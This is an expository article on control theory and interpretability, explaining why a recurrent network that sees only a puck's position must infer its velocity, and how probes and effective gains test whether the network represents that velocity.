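# How recurrent networks that observe only part of a system come to represent hidden variables such as velocity

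## Partially observed systems, recurrent networks and feedback

In a partially observed system, the controller receives measurements of only some of the quantities that determine what the system does next. Suppose a controller can push a puck left or right along a line on ice and has to bring it to rest at a mark, but receives only the puck's position at each moment. The correct push also depends on the puck's velocity, which a single position measurement does not reveal. If the puck is to the right of the mark and already sliding back quickly, the controller should brake it. If it is at the same spot but sliding away, the controller should push it hard to the left.

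The sequence of positions contains information about the velocity, so a controller that keeps some record of the past can make up for the missing measurement. A recurrent neural network, a network of simple units that carries its activity over from each time step to the next, can keep such a record. The designer doesn't have to build in a way to estimate velocity. They choose a task and a training procedure, which adjusts the network's connections until the puck moves as the task requires. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, followed this process in a task almost identical to the puck task. They were motivated partly by neuroscience, where recurrent networks serve as models of brain circuits and where animals also have to act on incomplete information.

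### The puck as a system with a hidden variable

FBSwiki's *System Modeling*, a chapter summary that accompanies a control textbook, defines the state of a system as the set of variables that summarize its past for the purpose of predicting its future. For the puck, the state is two numbers, position and velocity. Anyone who knows both, and the next push, can compute the puck's next position and velocity without knowing its earlier path. The push is the control signal, written u, and the measurement that the controller receives is the observation, written y. A hidden variable is a part of the state that the controller never receives as input, which here is velocity. Engineers say that such a controller works from partial-state feedback.

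With the mark at position zero, a puck of mass one, no friction and time running in steps of one unit, the whole system fits in three lines:

position(t+1) = position(t) + velocity(t)

velocity(t+1) = velocity(t) + u(t)

y(t) = position(t)

This system is called the discrete-time double integrator because velocity adds up the control signals and position adds up the velocities. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, describes the continuous-time version as a brick of unit mass on a frictionless surface, with a horizontal force as the control signal. Ger and Barak write the discrete version in matrix form as x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) and y(t) = C x(t). Here x stacks position on top of velocity, A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), B is the column (0, 1), and C is the row (1, 0), whose zero leaves velocity out of y.

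For example, two pucks at position 1, one with velocity +0.5 and the other with velocity −0.5, both produce the observation 1. A controller that uses only the current observation must therefore push them equally, say with u = −0.5. One step later, the first puck has stopped at position 1.5, while the second is at 0.5 with velocity −1. After another step, the second puck is at −0.5, past the mark and still moving away from it.

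The equations also contain a delay. A push at step t changes the velocity at step t+1 and the position only at step t+2, so its effect takes two steps to reach the observation. (Under a constant push u lasting one unit of time, a real puck would also travel an extra distance of u/2 during that time. The discrete equations leave this out.)

Tedrake's controller receives both position and velocity, so its task is easier than the one considered here. It can apply the force u = −k1·position − k2·velocity, where k1 and k2 are the feedback gains. The first term pulls the puck toward the mark and the second brakes it. For a cost that adds the squares of position, velocity and force, Tedrake shows that the best gains for the continuous-time brick are k1 = 1 and k2 = √3. A controller that receives only position can compute the first term directly but has to find a substitute for the second.

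One common substitute is to give the controller several recent observations at each step. Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, describe this as a hand-crafted solution. They note that researchers often use it in tasks that involve vision, because a single still image carries no information about velocity but a controller can estimate velocity from several frames. The designer must know in advance that velocity is missing and that a few frames will reveal it, whereas with a recurrent network, training determines what information is needed and how to extract it from past observations.

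### The recurrent network and its state

The network in Ger and Barak's study has N units, a hundred of them in practice, and each unit holds one number, its activity. The vector h collects these activities. At every step the network updates h and computes a push from it:

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + m y(t+1))

u(t+1) = zᵀ h(t+1)

The vector m holds the input weights. Each unit receives the puck's position multiplied by its own entry of m, so the same measurement affects the hundred units with different strengths and signs. The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, where the entry in row i and column j sets how much the previous activity of unit j contributes to the next activity of unit i. The vector z holds the output weights, and the push is zᵀh, a weighted sum of all the activities. The function φ acts on each unit separately. In Ger and Barak's simulations it is the hyperbolic tangent, which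 is close to a straight line for small values and levels off at −1 and +1. For their mathematical analysis they replace it with the identity, which makes the network linear.

The network's memory depends on its recurrent weights, W. If every entry of W were zero, h would depend only on the current position, and the network would have the same limitation as the controller that had to push both pucks equally. With nonzero recurrent weights, h(t+1) also depends on h(t), and through it on all the earlier positions. The network does not receive its earlier pushes as a separate input, but each push is a weighted sum of activities that the network carries forward, so h can also retain information about the pushes.

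Heess and colleagues point out that the best action in a partially observed task may depend on the entire history of observations and actions. No practical controller can store a history that keeps growing, so a recurrent network has to compress it into a fixed number of values. Training determines which information the network keeps.

Machine learning and control engineering use the word "hidden" differently. Machine learning papers usually call h the network's "hidden state" because it lies between input and output, even though a researcher can print out every entry of h at every step. Velocity is hidden in the control engineer's sense that no sensor measures it, so the network does not receive it. It is therefore safer to call h the "network state" and keep "hidden variable" for the velocity. Asking whether the network represents velocity then means asking how the network state relates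 to the velocity.

### Training with the loop closed and with the loop open

Before training, the network's weights are small random numbers and its pushes are useless. Training requires a loss, which measures how badly the network has done. Ger and Barak start the puck at a random position and a random velocity, both between −2 and 2, and let the network steer it for an episode of 50 steps. The loss is the squared position plus the squared velocity, averaged over those steps. It can also include a penalty for forceful pushing, which they leave out of their main experiments. The training procedure therefore uses the puck's velocity to compute the loss, but the network never receives velocity as an input, either during training or afterwards.

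Gradient descent then improves the weights in small steps. At each step, a program computes the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 10,200 weights in a network of this size and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the network runs through time, the calculation traces each weight's effects through the episode, from later time steps back to earlier ones. This procedure is called backpropagation through time. By 2015 Heess and colleagues had used it to train recurrent controllers that swing up a pendulum, or a pole on a moving cart, without velocity input.

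What the slope measures depends on how the network connects to the puck. FBSwiki's *Introduction* calls a system closed loop when its parts influence each other in a cycle, and open loop when something breaks the cycle. The same terms distinguish two ways of training. In closed-loop training, the network's pushes move the puck, and the puck's new position is the network's next input. Suppose the push at step 5 is slightly too strong. This changes the velocity at step 6 and the position at step 7, and from then on it changes every input to the network and every push. The loss adds up all these effects, so the gradient accounts for them.

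In open-loop training, a network's outputs do not affect its inputs. Ger and Barak take a network that already performs the task (the teacher), feed it a stream of random numbers in place of positions, and record its outputs. A second network (the student) receives the same stream, and its loss is the average squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. If the student's output at step 5 is slightly too strong, that error raises the loss but does not change the input at step 6, which still comes from the random stream.

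The distinction applies only to training. After open-loop training, a researcher can connect the student to a puck in a closed loop and measure how well it steers, using the same loss as for the other network. Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights can therefore be compared on the same test after being trained differently.

Ger and Barak class their closed-loop method as a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning that adjusts a controller's parameters directly to improve its score. They list computing the gradient directly as one of their simplifications. In reinforcement learning, the gradient is often only approximate, and rewards are sometimes rare.

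### Eigenvalues and stability

Feedback can make a system unstable (FBSwiki). A controller that always pushes a little too hard or a little too late can add energy to the puck at every swing. The standard test for instability uses eigenvalues.

Take any linear system that multiplies its state by the same matrix M at every step. An eigenvector of M is a direction that the matrix leaves unchanged apart from a scaling, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call the resulting motion a mode. A system that starts exactly along an eigenvector stays on that line, and its distance from the origin changes by the factor λ at each step. Any other starting point is a weighted sum of modes, provided the matrix has enough independent eigenvectors, and each mode then evolves as if the others were absent. Two modes that both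 start at size 1 show how far apart small differences in λ can lead:

λ = 1.1: 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.331, … and about 117 after 50 steps

λ = 0.9: 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, … and about 0.005 after 50 steps

A single growing mode can keep the system from settling, because it eventually outgrows all the shrinking ones, however small it was at the start. A discrete-time system therefore settles to rest from every starting point only if all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, or, as Freeman, Adalsteinsson and Chen (2024) put it in *Connection between Continuous Time and Discrete Time State-Space Control*, if they all lie within the unit circle. The largest of these absolute values is the spectral radius, so the test is whether the spectral radius is less than 1.

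The unit circle matters because eigenvalues can be complex numbers. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, and each pair describes an oscillation. The absolute value, √(a² + b²), sets how much the oscillation grows or shrinks per step, and the angle in the complex plane sets its frequency. Freeman and colleagues work through a frictionless pendulum sampled twenty times a second, whose eigenvalues are 0.9888 ± 0.1494i. Their absolute value is 1, so the pendulum's amplitude stays constant. When they replace the exact discrete equations with a simpler approximation, the absolute value rises just above 1 and the simulated pendulum swings ever wider. The same kind of approximation drops the extra u/2 from the puck's motion, which is a reason to compute the discrete double integrator's stability from its own equations.

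Without any pushes, the puck has two eigenvalues, both equal to 1. A puck at rest stays where it is, and a moving puck travels the same distance at every step. This is the exceptional case in which the matrix has too few independent eigenvectors, so the drift grows linearly and not by a constant factor. The ice neither slows the puck nor returns it to the mark, so the controller has to bring every eigenvalue of the combined system of puck and network inside the unit circle. For a network with hyperbolic-tangent units, the test applies to small motions around the mark, where the units behave almost linearly.

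The loss over a 50-step episode measures stability only roughly. A mode with λ = 1.01 grows by a factor of about 1.6 in 50 steps, which adds little to the average loss, but it would carry the puck away without limit if the episode never ended. A network can therefore lower its loss over a short episode while the system it belongs to remains unstable.

### What there is to explain

Which controllers that receive only position can bring the puck to rest, and what must they carry over from one step to the next? This part of the problem concerns the task and doesn't depend on training a network. Control engineers have long built observers, which estimate the full state from past observations and control signals. Whether a successful network must contain something like an observer, or can succeed with less, is a mathematical question.

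Evidence about a particular network is harder to interpret. Its state is a list of a hundred activities, and a researcher may be able to fit a simple formula, called a probe, that estimates the velocity from that list. The fit alone does not show whether the network's pushes depend on what the probe has found. We therefore need to decide what evidence would distinguish a representation of velocity from a correlation that an outside observer can use.

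The network starts with random weights and forms its representations during training. To watch a representation form, a researcher has to save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. The researcher also has to choose measurements that remain comparable across checkpoints, even as the quality of the steering changes and alters the range of positions and velocities the puck passes through.

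## Why steering a mass to rest requires memory

The simplest controller for the puck, called a proportional controller, has no memory. It pushes toward the mark in proportion to the distance, u = −k·y, where k is a fixed gain. A linear network whose recurrent weights are all zero can only implement proportional control, because its push is always zᵀm times the current position, so k = −zᵀm.

### Pushing on position alone

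Under proportional control, the puck moves according to

position(t+1) = position(t) + velocity(t)

velocity(t+1) = velocity(t) − k·position(t)

The eigenvalues of this system solve (1 − λ)² = −k, so they are λ = 1 ± i√k, with absolute value √(1+k). This is greater than 1 for every positive k, so any gain that pulls the puck toward the mark makes it swing ever wider. A negative k pushes the puck away from the mark, and one eigenvalue is then 1 + √|k|, also greater than 1. With k = 0 the puck drifts. Ger and Barak obtain the same eigenvalues for their network when they set its recurrent weights to zero.

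A short calculation confirms this without eigenvalues. The quantity k·position² + velocity² acts as an energy. If we substitute the two equations above and expand the squares, the cross terms cancel, and each step multiplies the energy by exactly 1+k. At k = 0.1, the energy grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, over a 50-step episode, and the amplitude grows by the square root of that, or about 11. A gain of 0.01 limits the amplitude growth to a factor of about 1.3, but a full swing then takes about 63 steps, so the puck may need about 30 steps to get back to the mark.

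Part of the trouble is that each push is set by the puck's position at the start of a time step and isn't adjusted as the puck moves during the step, so it always acts a little late. In continuous time this delay disappears, but proportional control still fails. A force that depends only on position has a potential energy, as a spring does, and the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. The puck therefore crosses the mark at the same speed every time. To bring it to rest, the controller has to remove energy by pushing against the direction of motion, which it cannot determine from the current position alone.

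A more elaborate function of position doesn't help much. Suppose the push is u = −g(y), where g is any smooth function that never decreases as y increases. One step of the motion then multiplies small areas in the position–velocity plane by 1 + g′(y), which is never less than 1, so areas never shrink. But if every state in a patch came to rest at the mark, the patch's area would have to shrink to zero. The set of starting states that come to rest there therefore has zero area, and a puck with a randomly chosen start has zero probability of being in it.

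### What one stored number supplies

The difference between two successive positions, y(t) − y(t−1), is the velocity that the puck had at step t−1. Since then, the last push has changed the velocity by u(t−1). The current velocity is therefore

v(t) = y(t) − y(t−1) + u(t−1)

The two pucks that started at position 1 with velocities +0.5 and −0.5 both received a push of −0.5. One step later, the first was at 1.5 and the second at 0.5. The formula gives 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0 for the first and 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1 for the second, which are their true velocities after the push.

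Control engineers call a system observable if its observations over some stretch of time, together with the control signals, determine its full state. Two observations are enough for the puck. After subtracting the known effects of the pushes, the first observation is the initial position and the second is the initial position plus the initial velocity, so together they determine both. To test a system with n state variables, engineers stack the rows C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ into a matrix and check whether it has rank n. For the puck, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the matrix has rank 2.

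Memory cannot recover the full state of a system that is not observable. If the controller received the puck's velocity instead of its position, both rows of the observability matrix would be (0, 1) and the rank would be 1. The controller could add up the velocities to find how far the puck had moved, but it could not work out where the puck started, however many velocities it stored. The puck task is solvable because the missing variable, velocity, affects the position, which the controller measures.

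An observer carries out this reconstruction as the system runs. The formula seems to require two stored numbers, the previous position and the previous push, but it only uses the difference between them. After each push the controller can store

r(t) = u(t) − y(t)

and at the next step compute v(t+1) = y(t+1) + r(t). One number is enough because the sensor supplies the position afresh at every step, leaving only one variable to reconstruct. A recurrent network can hold such a number as a weighted sum of its activities. At the very first step there is nothing to store yet, and the controller has to push without any evidence about the velocity.

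### How hard to brake

Once the controller has both numbers, it can use the law u = −k1·position − k2·velocity. Ger and Barak give the eigenvalues for this case as the roots of

λ² − (2 − k2)λ + (1 − k2 + k1) = 0

Both roots lie inside the unit circle exactly when

0 < k1 < k2 < 2 + k1/2

In the (k1, k2) plane, this region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4). The controller fails in a different way beyond each side. If k1 is zero or negative, nothing pulls the puck toward the mark. If k1 exceeds k2, the braking is too weak for the pull, and the oscillation grows. If k2 exceeds 2 + k1/2, the controller brakes so hard that it overcorrects by more at each step. Proportional control has k2 = 0, so it always lies outside the triangle.

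Many pairs of gains are stable, and the loss determines which is best. Tedrake's gains of 1 and √3 minimize a loss that includes force, whereas the loss in Ger and Barak's main experiments includes only squared position and squared velocity. When that loss is summed over an unlimited number of steps, the best gains take a few lines to derive.

The push at step t cannot change the next position, which is already fixed at s = position(t) + velocity(t). It can set the next velocity, w, to any value, since force costs nothing. The remaining cost is s² + w² plus whatever follows from the position after that, which is s + w. Because every term is a square, the lowest achievable cost from s onward has the form c·s² for some constant c, and

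c·s² = minimum over w of [ s² + w² + c·(s + w)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = −s·c/(1+c). Putting this back into the equation gives c² = c + 1, so c is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and w = −0.618·s. The best next velocity is thus −0.618 times the next position. The push that produces it is

u = −0.618·position − 1.618·velocity

With these gains, the eigenvalues are 0 and 0.382. The puck starts at position 1 with velocity 0.5, and the controller assumes zero velocity for its first push, then uses the stored number. The puck moves through positions 1, 1.5, 1.382, 0.528, 0.202 and 0.077. From the fourth position onward, each is 0.382 times the one before.

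This derivation is a small case of the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard method for finding the best linear controller when the dynamics are linear and the quantity to be minimized is a sum of squares. In larger systems the constant c becomes a matrix, which engineers find by solving a Riccati equation.

The derivation also shows how much worse the controller does without measuring velocity. Suppose the puck starts at random, as in Ger and Barak's task, and the controller pushes as soon as it has the first position. If it also measured velocity, its expected total cost after the start would be about 4.3. With position alone, the best it can do on the first step is to assume zero velocity, and the expected total cost rises to about 13.5. The whole difference comes from that first push, because the controller has the exact velocity from the second observation onward.

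### Can a controller succeed with less than the velocity?

Ger and Barak write that reaching the stable regime "requires the RNN to infer velocity". The argument so far supports a weaker claim, that a fixed rule based on current position fails and that a rule with access to velocity can succeed. Some controllers of neither kind also succeed.

Consider a controller that stores the last position but ignores its own last push. Its estimate of the velocity is y(t) − y(t−1), which is one step out of date. The push is then

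u(t) = −k1·y(t) − k2·[y(t) − y(t−1)]

The puck's equations can be combined into position(t+2) − 2·position(t+1) + position(t) = u(t). Substituting the push gives the eigenvalue equation

λ³ − 2λ² + (1 + k1 + k2)λ − k2 = 0

The Jury test gives inequalities that hold exactly when all roots of a polynomial lie inside the unit circle. Here they reduce to 0 < k1 < k2(1 − k2). The gains k1 = 0.1 and k2 = 0.5 satisfy this condition, since k2(1 − k2) = 0.25. The controller therefore brings the puck to rest, even though its velocity estimate is wrong whenever the previous push was not zero.

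The controller that uses the outdated estimate performs worse because its position gain can never exceed 0.25, so it can only pull the puck gently toward the mark. When the puck starts at rest at position 1 and the gains are 0.1 and 0.5, the total loss is about 2.8, compared with 1.6 for the best controller. Using the best controller's gains with the outdated estimate makes the puck diverge. A controller can therefore be stable with a poor estimate if its gains suit that estimate, but it needs a better estimate to achieve a low loss.

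A controller can also bring the puck to rest using memory that contains no information about the puck. Suppose it alternates between two proportional gains, 1.8 on one step and −0.8 on the next, so that it pushes strongly toward the mark and then more weakly away from it. Either gain alone is unstable. If the −0.8 comes first, the matrix for two steps together has rows (1.8, 2) and (−1, −0.8). Its eigenvalues are complex, with absolute value √0.56, or about 0.75, so the puck comes to rest. The controller only needs to remember whether the current step is odd or even. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed a fixed rule, and it shows that needing memory is different from needing to know the velocity.

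Friction can remove the need for memory. If the surface removes a fraction f of the velocity at each step, the second equation becomes velocity(t+1) = (1 − f)·velocity(t) + u(t). Under proportional control, the eigenvalue equation is then the same as for the frictionless puck with full-state feedback, with f in place of k2, because the surface does the braking that the controller would otherwise have to do. For f between 0 and 1, any positive gain below f brings the puck to rest. But the controller can't change f, which limits how quickly the puck can settle. With f = 0.2, the best proportional gain shrinks the motion by only 10 percent per step.

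The table compares these cases by spectral radius.

| Surface and controller | Carried from step to step | Long-run factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| No friction, position gain 0.1 | Nothing | 1.05 |
| No friction, exact velocity, gains 0.618 and 1.618 | One number (last push minus last position) | 0.38 |
| No friction, outdated velocity, gains 0.1 and 0.5 | Last position | 0.81 |
| No friction, outdated velocity, gains 0.618 and 1.618 | Last position | 1.53 |
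| No friction, position gain alternating between 1.8 and −0.8 | Odd or even step | 0.87 on average |
| Friction 0.2, position gain 0.1 | Nothing | 0.95 |

The need for velocity depends on the goal as well as the surface. If the mass only had to cross the mark, proportional control would be enough on a frictionless surface, because the mass would keep crossing the mark as its oscillation grew. Velocity matters because the mass must come to rest, and an accurate estimate of it lowers the loss. Whether the outdated difference in the third row counts as a representation of velocity depends on how one defines representation.

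### Noisy measurements and beliefs

Now suppose that each position reading contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The two-point formula subtracts one reading from another, so its error has a standard deviation of √2·σ, or about 1.41σ, however many steps have passed. A controller can estimate the velocity more accurately by correcting the last ten readings for the known effects of its pushes and fitting a straight line through them. The slope of that line estimates the velocity with an error whose standard deviation is only about 0.11σ.

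The Kalman filter obtains this kind of improvement without storing all the readings. It keeps an estimate x̂ of the full state and updates it at each step. In the form that Ger and Barak give, the update is

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L(t)·(y(t) − C x̂(t))

The first two terms predict the next state from the current estimate and the push, using the system's equations. The term in parentheses is the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. The gain L(t) determines how far that difference shifts the estimate, and its value minimizes the expected squared error. When the sensor is noisy and the motion predictable, L is small and the estimate averages over many past readings. If random gusts also disturb the puck, old readings become less useful sooner and L is larger. L depends only on the system's equations and the sizes of the two kinds of noise, so an engineer can calculate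 it before any reading arrives.

With a fixed L, the same update is a general observer for systems without noise. Its estimation error evolves according to the matrix A − LC and does not depend on the pushes. For the puck, L = (2, 1) removes any initial error in two steps, giving the same result as the two-point formula.

The controller has to act on an estimate that may be wrong. For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the separation principle lets an engineer design the optimal controller in two independent parts. The engineer designs the best estimator as if there were no control problem and the best feedback gains K as if the state were measured exactly, then applies those gains to the estimate x̂. The controller and the system it controls, taken together, have the eigenvalues of A − BK and those of A − LC.

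The separation principle applies to the design of a controller and does not guarantee that a trained network contains a separate estimator and set of gains. Ger and Barak note that classical control treats estimation, feedback and identifying the system's equations as separate problems, while their network must solve all three at once during training.

For systems that are not linear, or whose noise is not Gaussian, a single best estimate may not be enough to choose the best action. The general summary of the past is the belief, the probability distribution over the current state given everything observed and done so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write its update in a form equivalent to

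b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) · ∫ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ds

Here b is the old belief, a the action and o′ the new observation. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s′. The integral uses the old belief to predict the new state, allowing for every state the system might have been in. O(o′ | s′) is the probability of receiving the observation o′ in state s′, and multiplying by it gives more weight to states that fit the observation. Rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to 1.

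In the noise-free puck task, the first observation fixes the position but leaves the belief uniform over velocities from −2 to 2. After the second observation, the belief shrinks to a single point. When the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the belief remains Gaussian, and the Kalman filter computes its mean and covariance.

The belief is a sufficient statistic for optimal control. As Lambrechts and colleagues explain, the best achievable score after any history depends on that history only through the belief. The same action is therefore best after any two histories that lead to the same belief. A controller can discard the rest of the past without performing worse, and it may be able to discard part of the belief too. In the linear-quadratic case, the best push depends on the center of the belief but not on its width. The controller with the outdated velocity uses even less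 information, but it performs worse.

### General theorems about controllers and models

Some well-known theorems in control theory and cybernetics prove something narrower than the stronger claim they seem to establish. They prove that any successful controller must contain a model of what it controls, but not in the ordinary sense of "model". If they did, the puck example would only illustrate a general law.

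The most famous slogan is the title of Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setting, an event S in the system and the regulator's response R determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response as a function of S.

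The proof first shows that all of an optimal regulator's responses to the same event must lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, shifting probability toward the one whose outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator would not have been optimal. The regulator can therefore keep one response for each event and drop the others without changing the outcomes.

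The "model" in this theorem is thus a rule that assigns a response to each event, and it may assign the same response to many events or to all of them. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other optimal regulators need not be models, though they call those regulators unnecessarily complex. Their measure of success also differs from the one in the puck task because it depends only on how predictable the outcomes are, so a regulator that always left the puck at position 7 would score perfectly. Their proof allows the response to depend on S in any way, so it doesn't address a regulator that receives only part of the state. In the thermostat example in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the regulator measures the temperature fluctuations it has to counteract.

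Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. He objects that people usually take modeling to mean reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them, as an observer does for the puck's velocity. The theorem does not show that a regulator must do this.

The internal model principle from control theory concerns disturbances and moving targets. Wonham (2018) states it as two assertions. If a controller receives the error and regulates perfectly, it has an internal model. If the perfect regulation also survives small changes to the system, the controller must be using error feedback as well as an internal model. In the classical version, the controller models the outside process that generates the disturbances or targets.

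Suppose a steady wind adds a constant amount d to the puck's velocity at every step. A controller with the law u = −k1·position − k2·velocity then brings the puck to rest at position d/k1, away from the mark. To hold the puck exactly at the mark, the controller has to keep applying u = −d while the position and velocity are both zero. It therefore needs an internal quantity that stays constant without any input, reproducing the wind's behavior. Without a disturbance, the principle requires no such quantity, and it gives no reason for the controller to store the velocity, which is part of the puck's own state.

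The assumptions behind the principle are also stronger than its name suggests. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four of them for a general version in discrete time:

1. The environment evolves on its own, unaffected by the controller or the system under control.
2. From every starting state, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
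3. Once it is there, the controller's state evolves without depending on its input.
4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

The third assumption rules out a controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth hard to justify. With only the first three, they still obtain a model, but of the whole system, including the controller. They stress that their model is a mapping between two descriptions and need not correspond to a separate mechanism inside the controller.

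A newer theorem covers controllers that receive only part of the state. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, it and its environment remain within a chosen set of good states forever. They prove that a person studying the system can then always attribute beliefs to the agent. The belief attributed to each internal state of the agent is the set of environment states that can occur together with it. These sets change from step to step like the conclusions of a careful reasoner who may forget information. The theorem applies to deterministic systems in discrete time, including the noise-free puck.

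The attributed model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the door is somewhere in the range where the doorstop works. They use such cases to explain why artificial life researchers have found many agents that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) instead measures regulation by how much shorter the shortest program that produces the system's output becomes. He proves that a larger reduction makes pairs of world and regulator that share more information more likely, but the result doesn't specify which variables the shared information concerns.

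The theorem of Virgo and colleagues attributes a model to both puck controllers, the memoryless one on a surface with friction and the observer-based one on ice. The first, like the doorstop, has a single internal state, so its attributed belief never changes. If the second starts with the correct stored number, its attributed belief contains exactly one velocity, which changes as the puck moves. Both controllers bring the puck to rest, so to tell them apart we have to look at how their internal states vary with the velocity.

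## What it means for a network to represent velocity

Researchers use the word "represent" for several relations between a network's activity and the world. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of the concept across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describes the weakest, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not anything uses the information. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a stricter definition, in which the activity must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activity to be wrong about the property.

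For the puck, these ideas give four separate claims about a network with state h:

1. Decodability: a formula fitted to h recovers the puck's velocity.
2. Velocity-dependent output: the push varies with the true velocity as it would under the law u = −k1·position − k2·velocity.
3. Causal use: if a researcher alters the part of h that encodes velocity, by an amount equivalent to a velocity change of δ, the push changes by −k2·δ.
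4. Information about the belief: h reduces the uncertainty about the belief b, so the mutual information I(h; b) is greater than zero.

A network can satisfy one of these claims and fail another.

### Decoding velocity from the network state

The usual test of decodability is a linear probe, which estimates the velocity as v̂ = aᵀh + b. Here b is a constant and a is a vector with one weight per unit. A researcher chooses both by least squares on some episodes, then scores the probe on other episodes with

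R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where v̄ is the mean velocity. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the mean scores 0.

A linear probe can score well on velocity using position alone. Suppose a puck starts with a random position and velocity from Ger and Barak's range, and nobody pushes it. Fast pucks travel far, so over a 50-step episode the best linear prediction of velocity from the current position has an R² of about 0.74. A probe on h is therefore informative only to the extent that it outperforms a probe on position.

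Beating that baseline does not require training either. Take a linear network with random weights, in which the recurrent weights are weak enough to shrink a typical vector to a tenth of its length at each step. Ger and Barak start their networks at this strength. If the network state starts at zero, then

h(t) = m·y(t) + Wm·y(t−1) + W²m·y(t−2) + …

Each past position leaves a trace along its own direction, and each trace is about ten times fainter than the next more recent one. The true velocity is y(t) − y(t−1) + u(t−1), and the push u(t−1) is itself a weighted sum of earlier positions. A probe therefore recovers the velocity exactly if it satisfies

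aᵀm = 1

aᵀWm = −1 + zᵀm

aᵀWʲm = zᵀWʲ⁻¹m for j = 2, 3, …

An episode of 50 steps imposes at most 50 such conditions on the probe's 100 weights. The random vectors m, Wm, W²m, … are linearly independent with probability 1, so some choice of weights satisfies every condition. The probe can therefore decode velocity perfectly from the second observation onward, before the network has learned anything.

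The network hardly uses this information. Its push depends on the previous position only through zᵀWm, which is typically about 0.01 in size, so its effective k2 is also about 0.01.

Noise makes a faint trace harder to read because the probe needs larger weights, which also amplify the noise. If the previous position is present at a tenth of its strength, the probe needs weights about ten times larger than those for reading the current position. Suppose the recording of each unit has an error with standard deviation 0.1, comparable to a typical activity early in an episode. The position estimate is then off by about 0.1 and the velocity estimate by about 1, which is close to the standard deviation of the starting velocities, 1.15.

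*Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) reports experiments in which researchers fed random numbers into networks with fixed connections and fitted linear decoders to recover the past inputs. The decoders worked better on networks connected in a chain than on randomly connected ones, both with and without noise.

Decoding results therefore need to be compared with those from an untrained network. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) made this comparison for a recurrent network trained to predict the next distance readings in the game Flappy Bird. It also tested an additional loss term that rewarded linear decodability of the bird's height, vertical velocity and rotation. With training on prediction alone, other features of the game were no more decodable than in an untrained network. They became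 more decodable than in the untrained network when the loss term was added, even though it did not include them.

### The effective gain

Velocity-dependent output concerns behavior, so a researcher can measure it without looking at h. Ger and Barak let a network steer, record the true position p, the true velocity v and the push u at every step, and choose the gains that minimize Σ(u + k1·p + k2·v)². The solution is

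k1 = (Σpv·Σvu − Σv²·Σpu) / D

k2 = (Σpv·Σpu − Σp²·Σvu) / D

D = Σp²·Σv² − (Σpv)²

This pair is the effective gain. The formulas divide by D, which is zero whenever velocity is an exact multiple of position throughout the data. Good control produces just this situation. Once a single mode with real eigenvalue λ dominates, each position is λ times the one before, so

velocity = (λ − 1)·position

From its second push onward, the best controller for the task without a force penalty keeps the velocity at −0.618 times the position. Position alone then predicts velocity with an R² of 1, and the regression can determine only the combination k1 − 0.618·k2, which equals −0.382.

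One member of this family is the gain pair (−0.382, 0), a memoryless controller that pushes the puck away from the mark. On the final approach, its pushes match the best controller's, because by then the puck needs only gentle braking. But any small deviation from the approach path grows by a factor of 1.618 per step under the memoryless controller and disappears under the best one.

The early steps of each episode contain the missing information, but the first push cannot depend on velocity, so including it distorts the regression. When the best controller that receives only position steers from random starts, a regression over whole episodes gives effective gains of about 0.46 and 1.14 instead of 0.618 and 1.618. Leaving out the first step recovers the actual gains.

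A more serious error arises with the odd-even controller, which alternates between position gains of −0.8 and 1.8 and stores nothing about the puck. Regressing its pushes on true position and velocity nevertheless gives a position gain of about 0.21 and a velocity gain of about 1.50, which are inside the region of stable gains, and the fit accounts for 75 percent of the variance of the pushes. The pushes correlate with velocity because the gain alternates. When the gain is −0.8, the puck is usually approaching the mark, so a push away from the mark opposes its motion. When the gain is 1.8, the puck is usually moving away, so a push toward the mark also opposes its motion.

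A linear network that has fixed weights and starts from zero cannot implement this rule, because the rule multiplies the position by a gain that depends on the step number. This restriction does not apply to the nonlinear networks in Ger and Barak's simulations, so for them the evidence from the effective gain needs support from another test.

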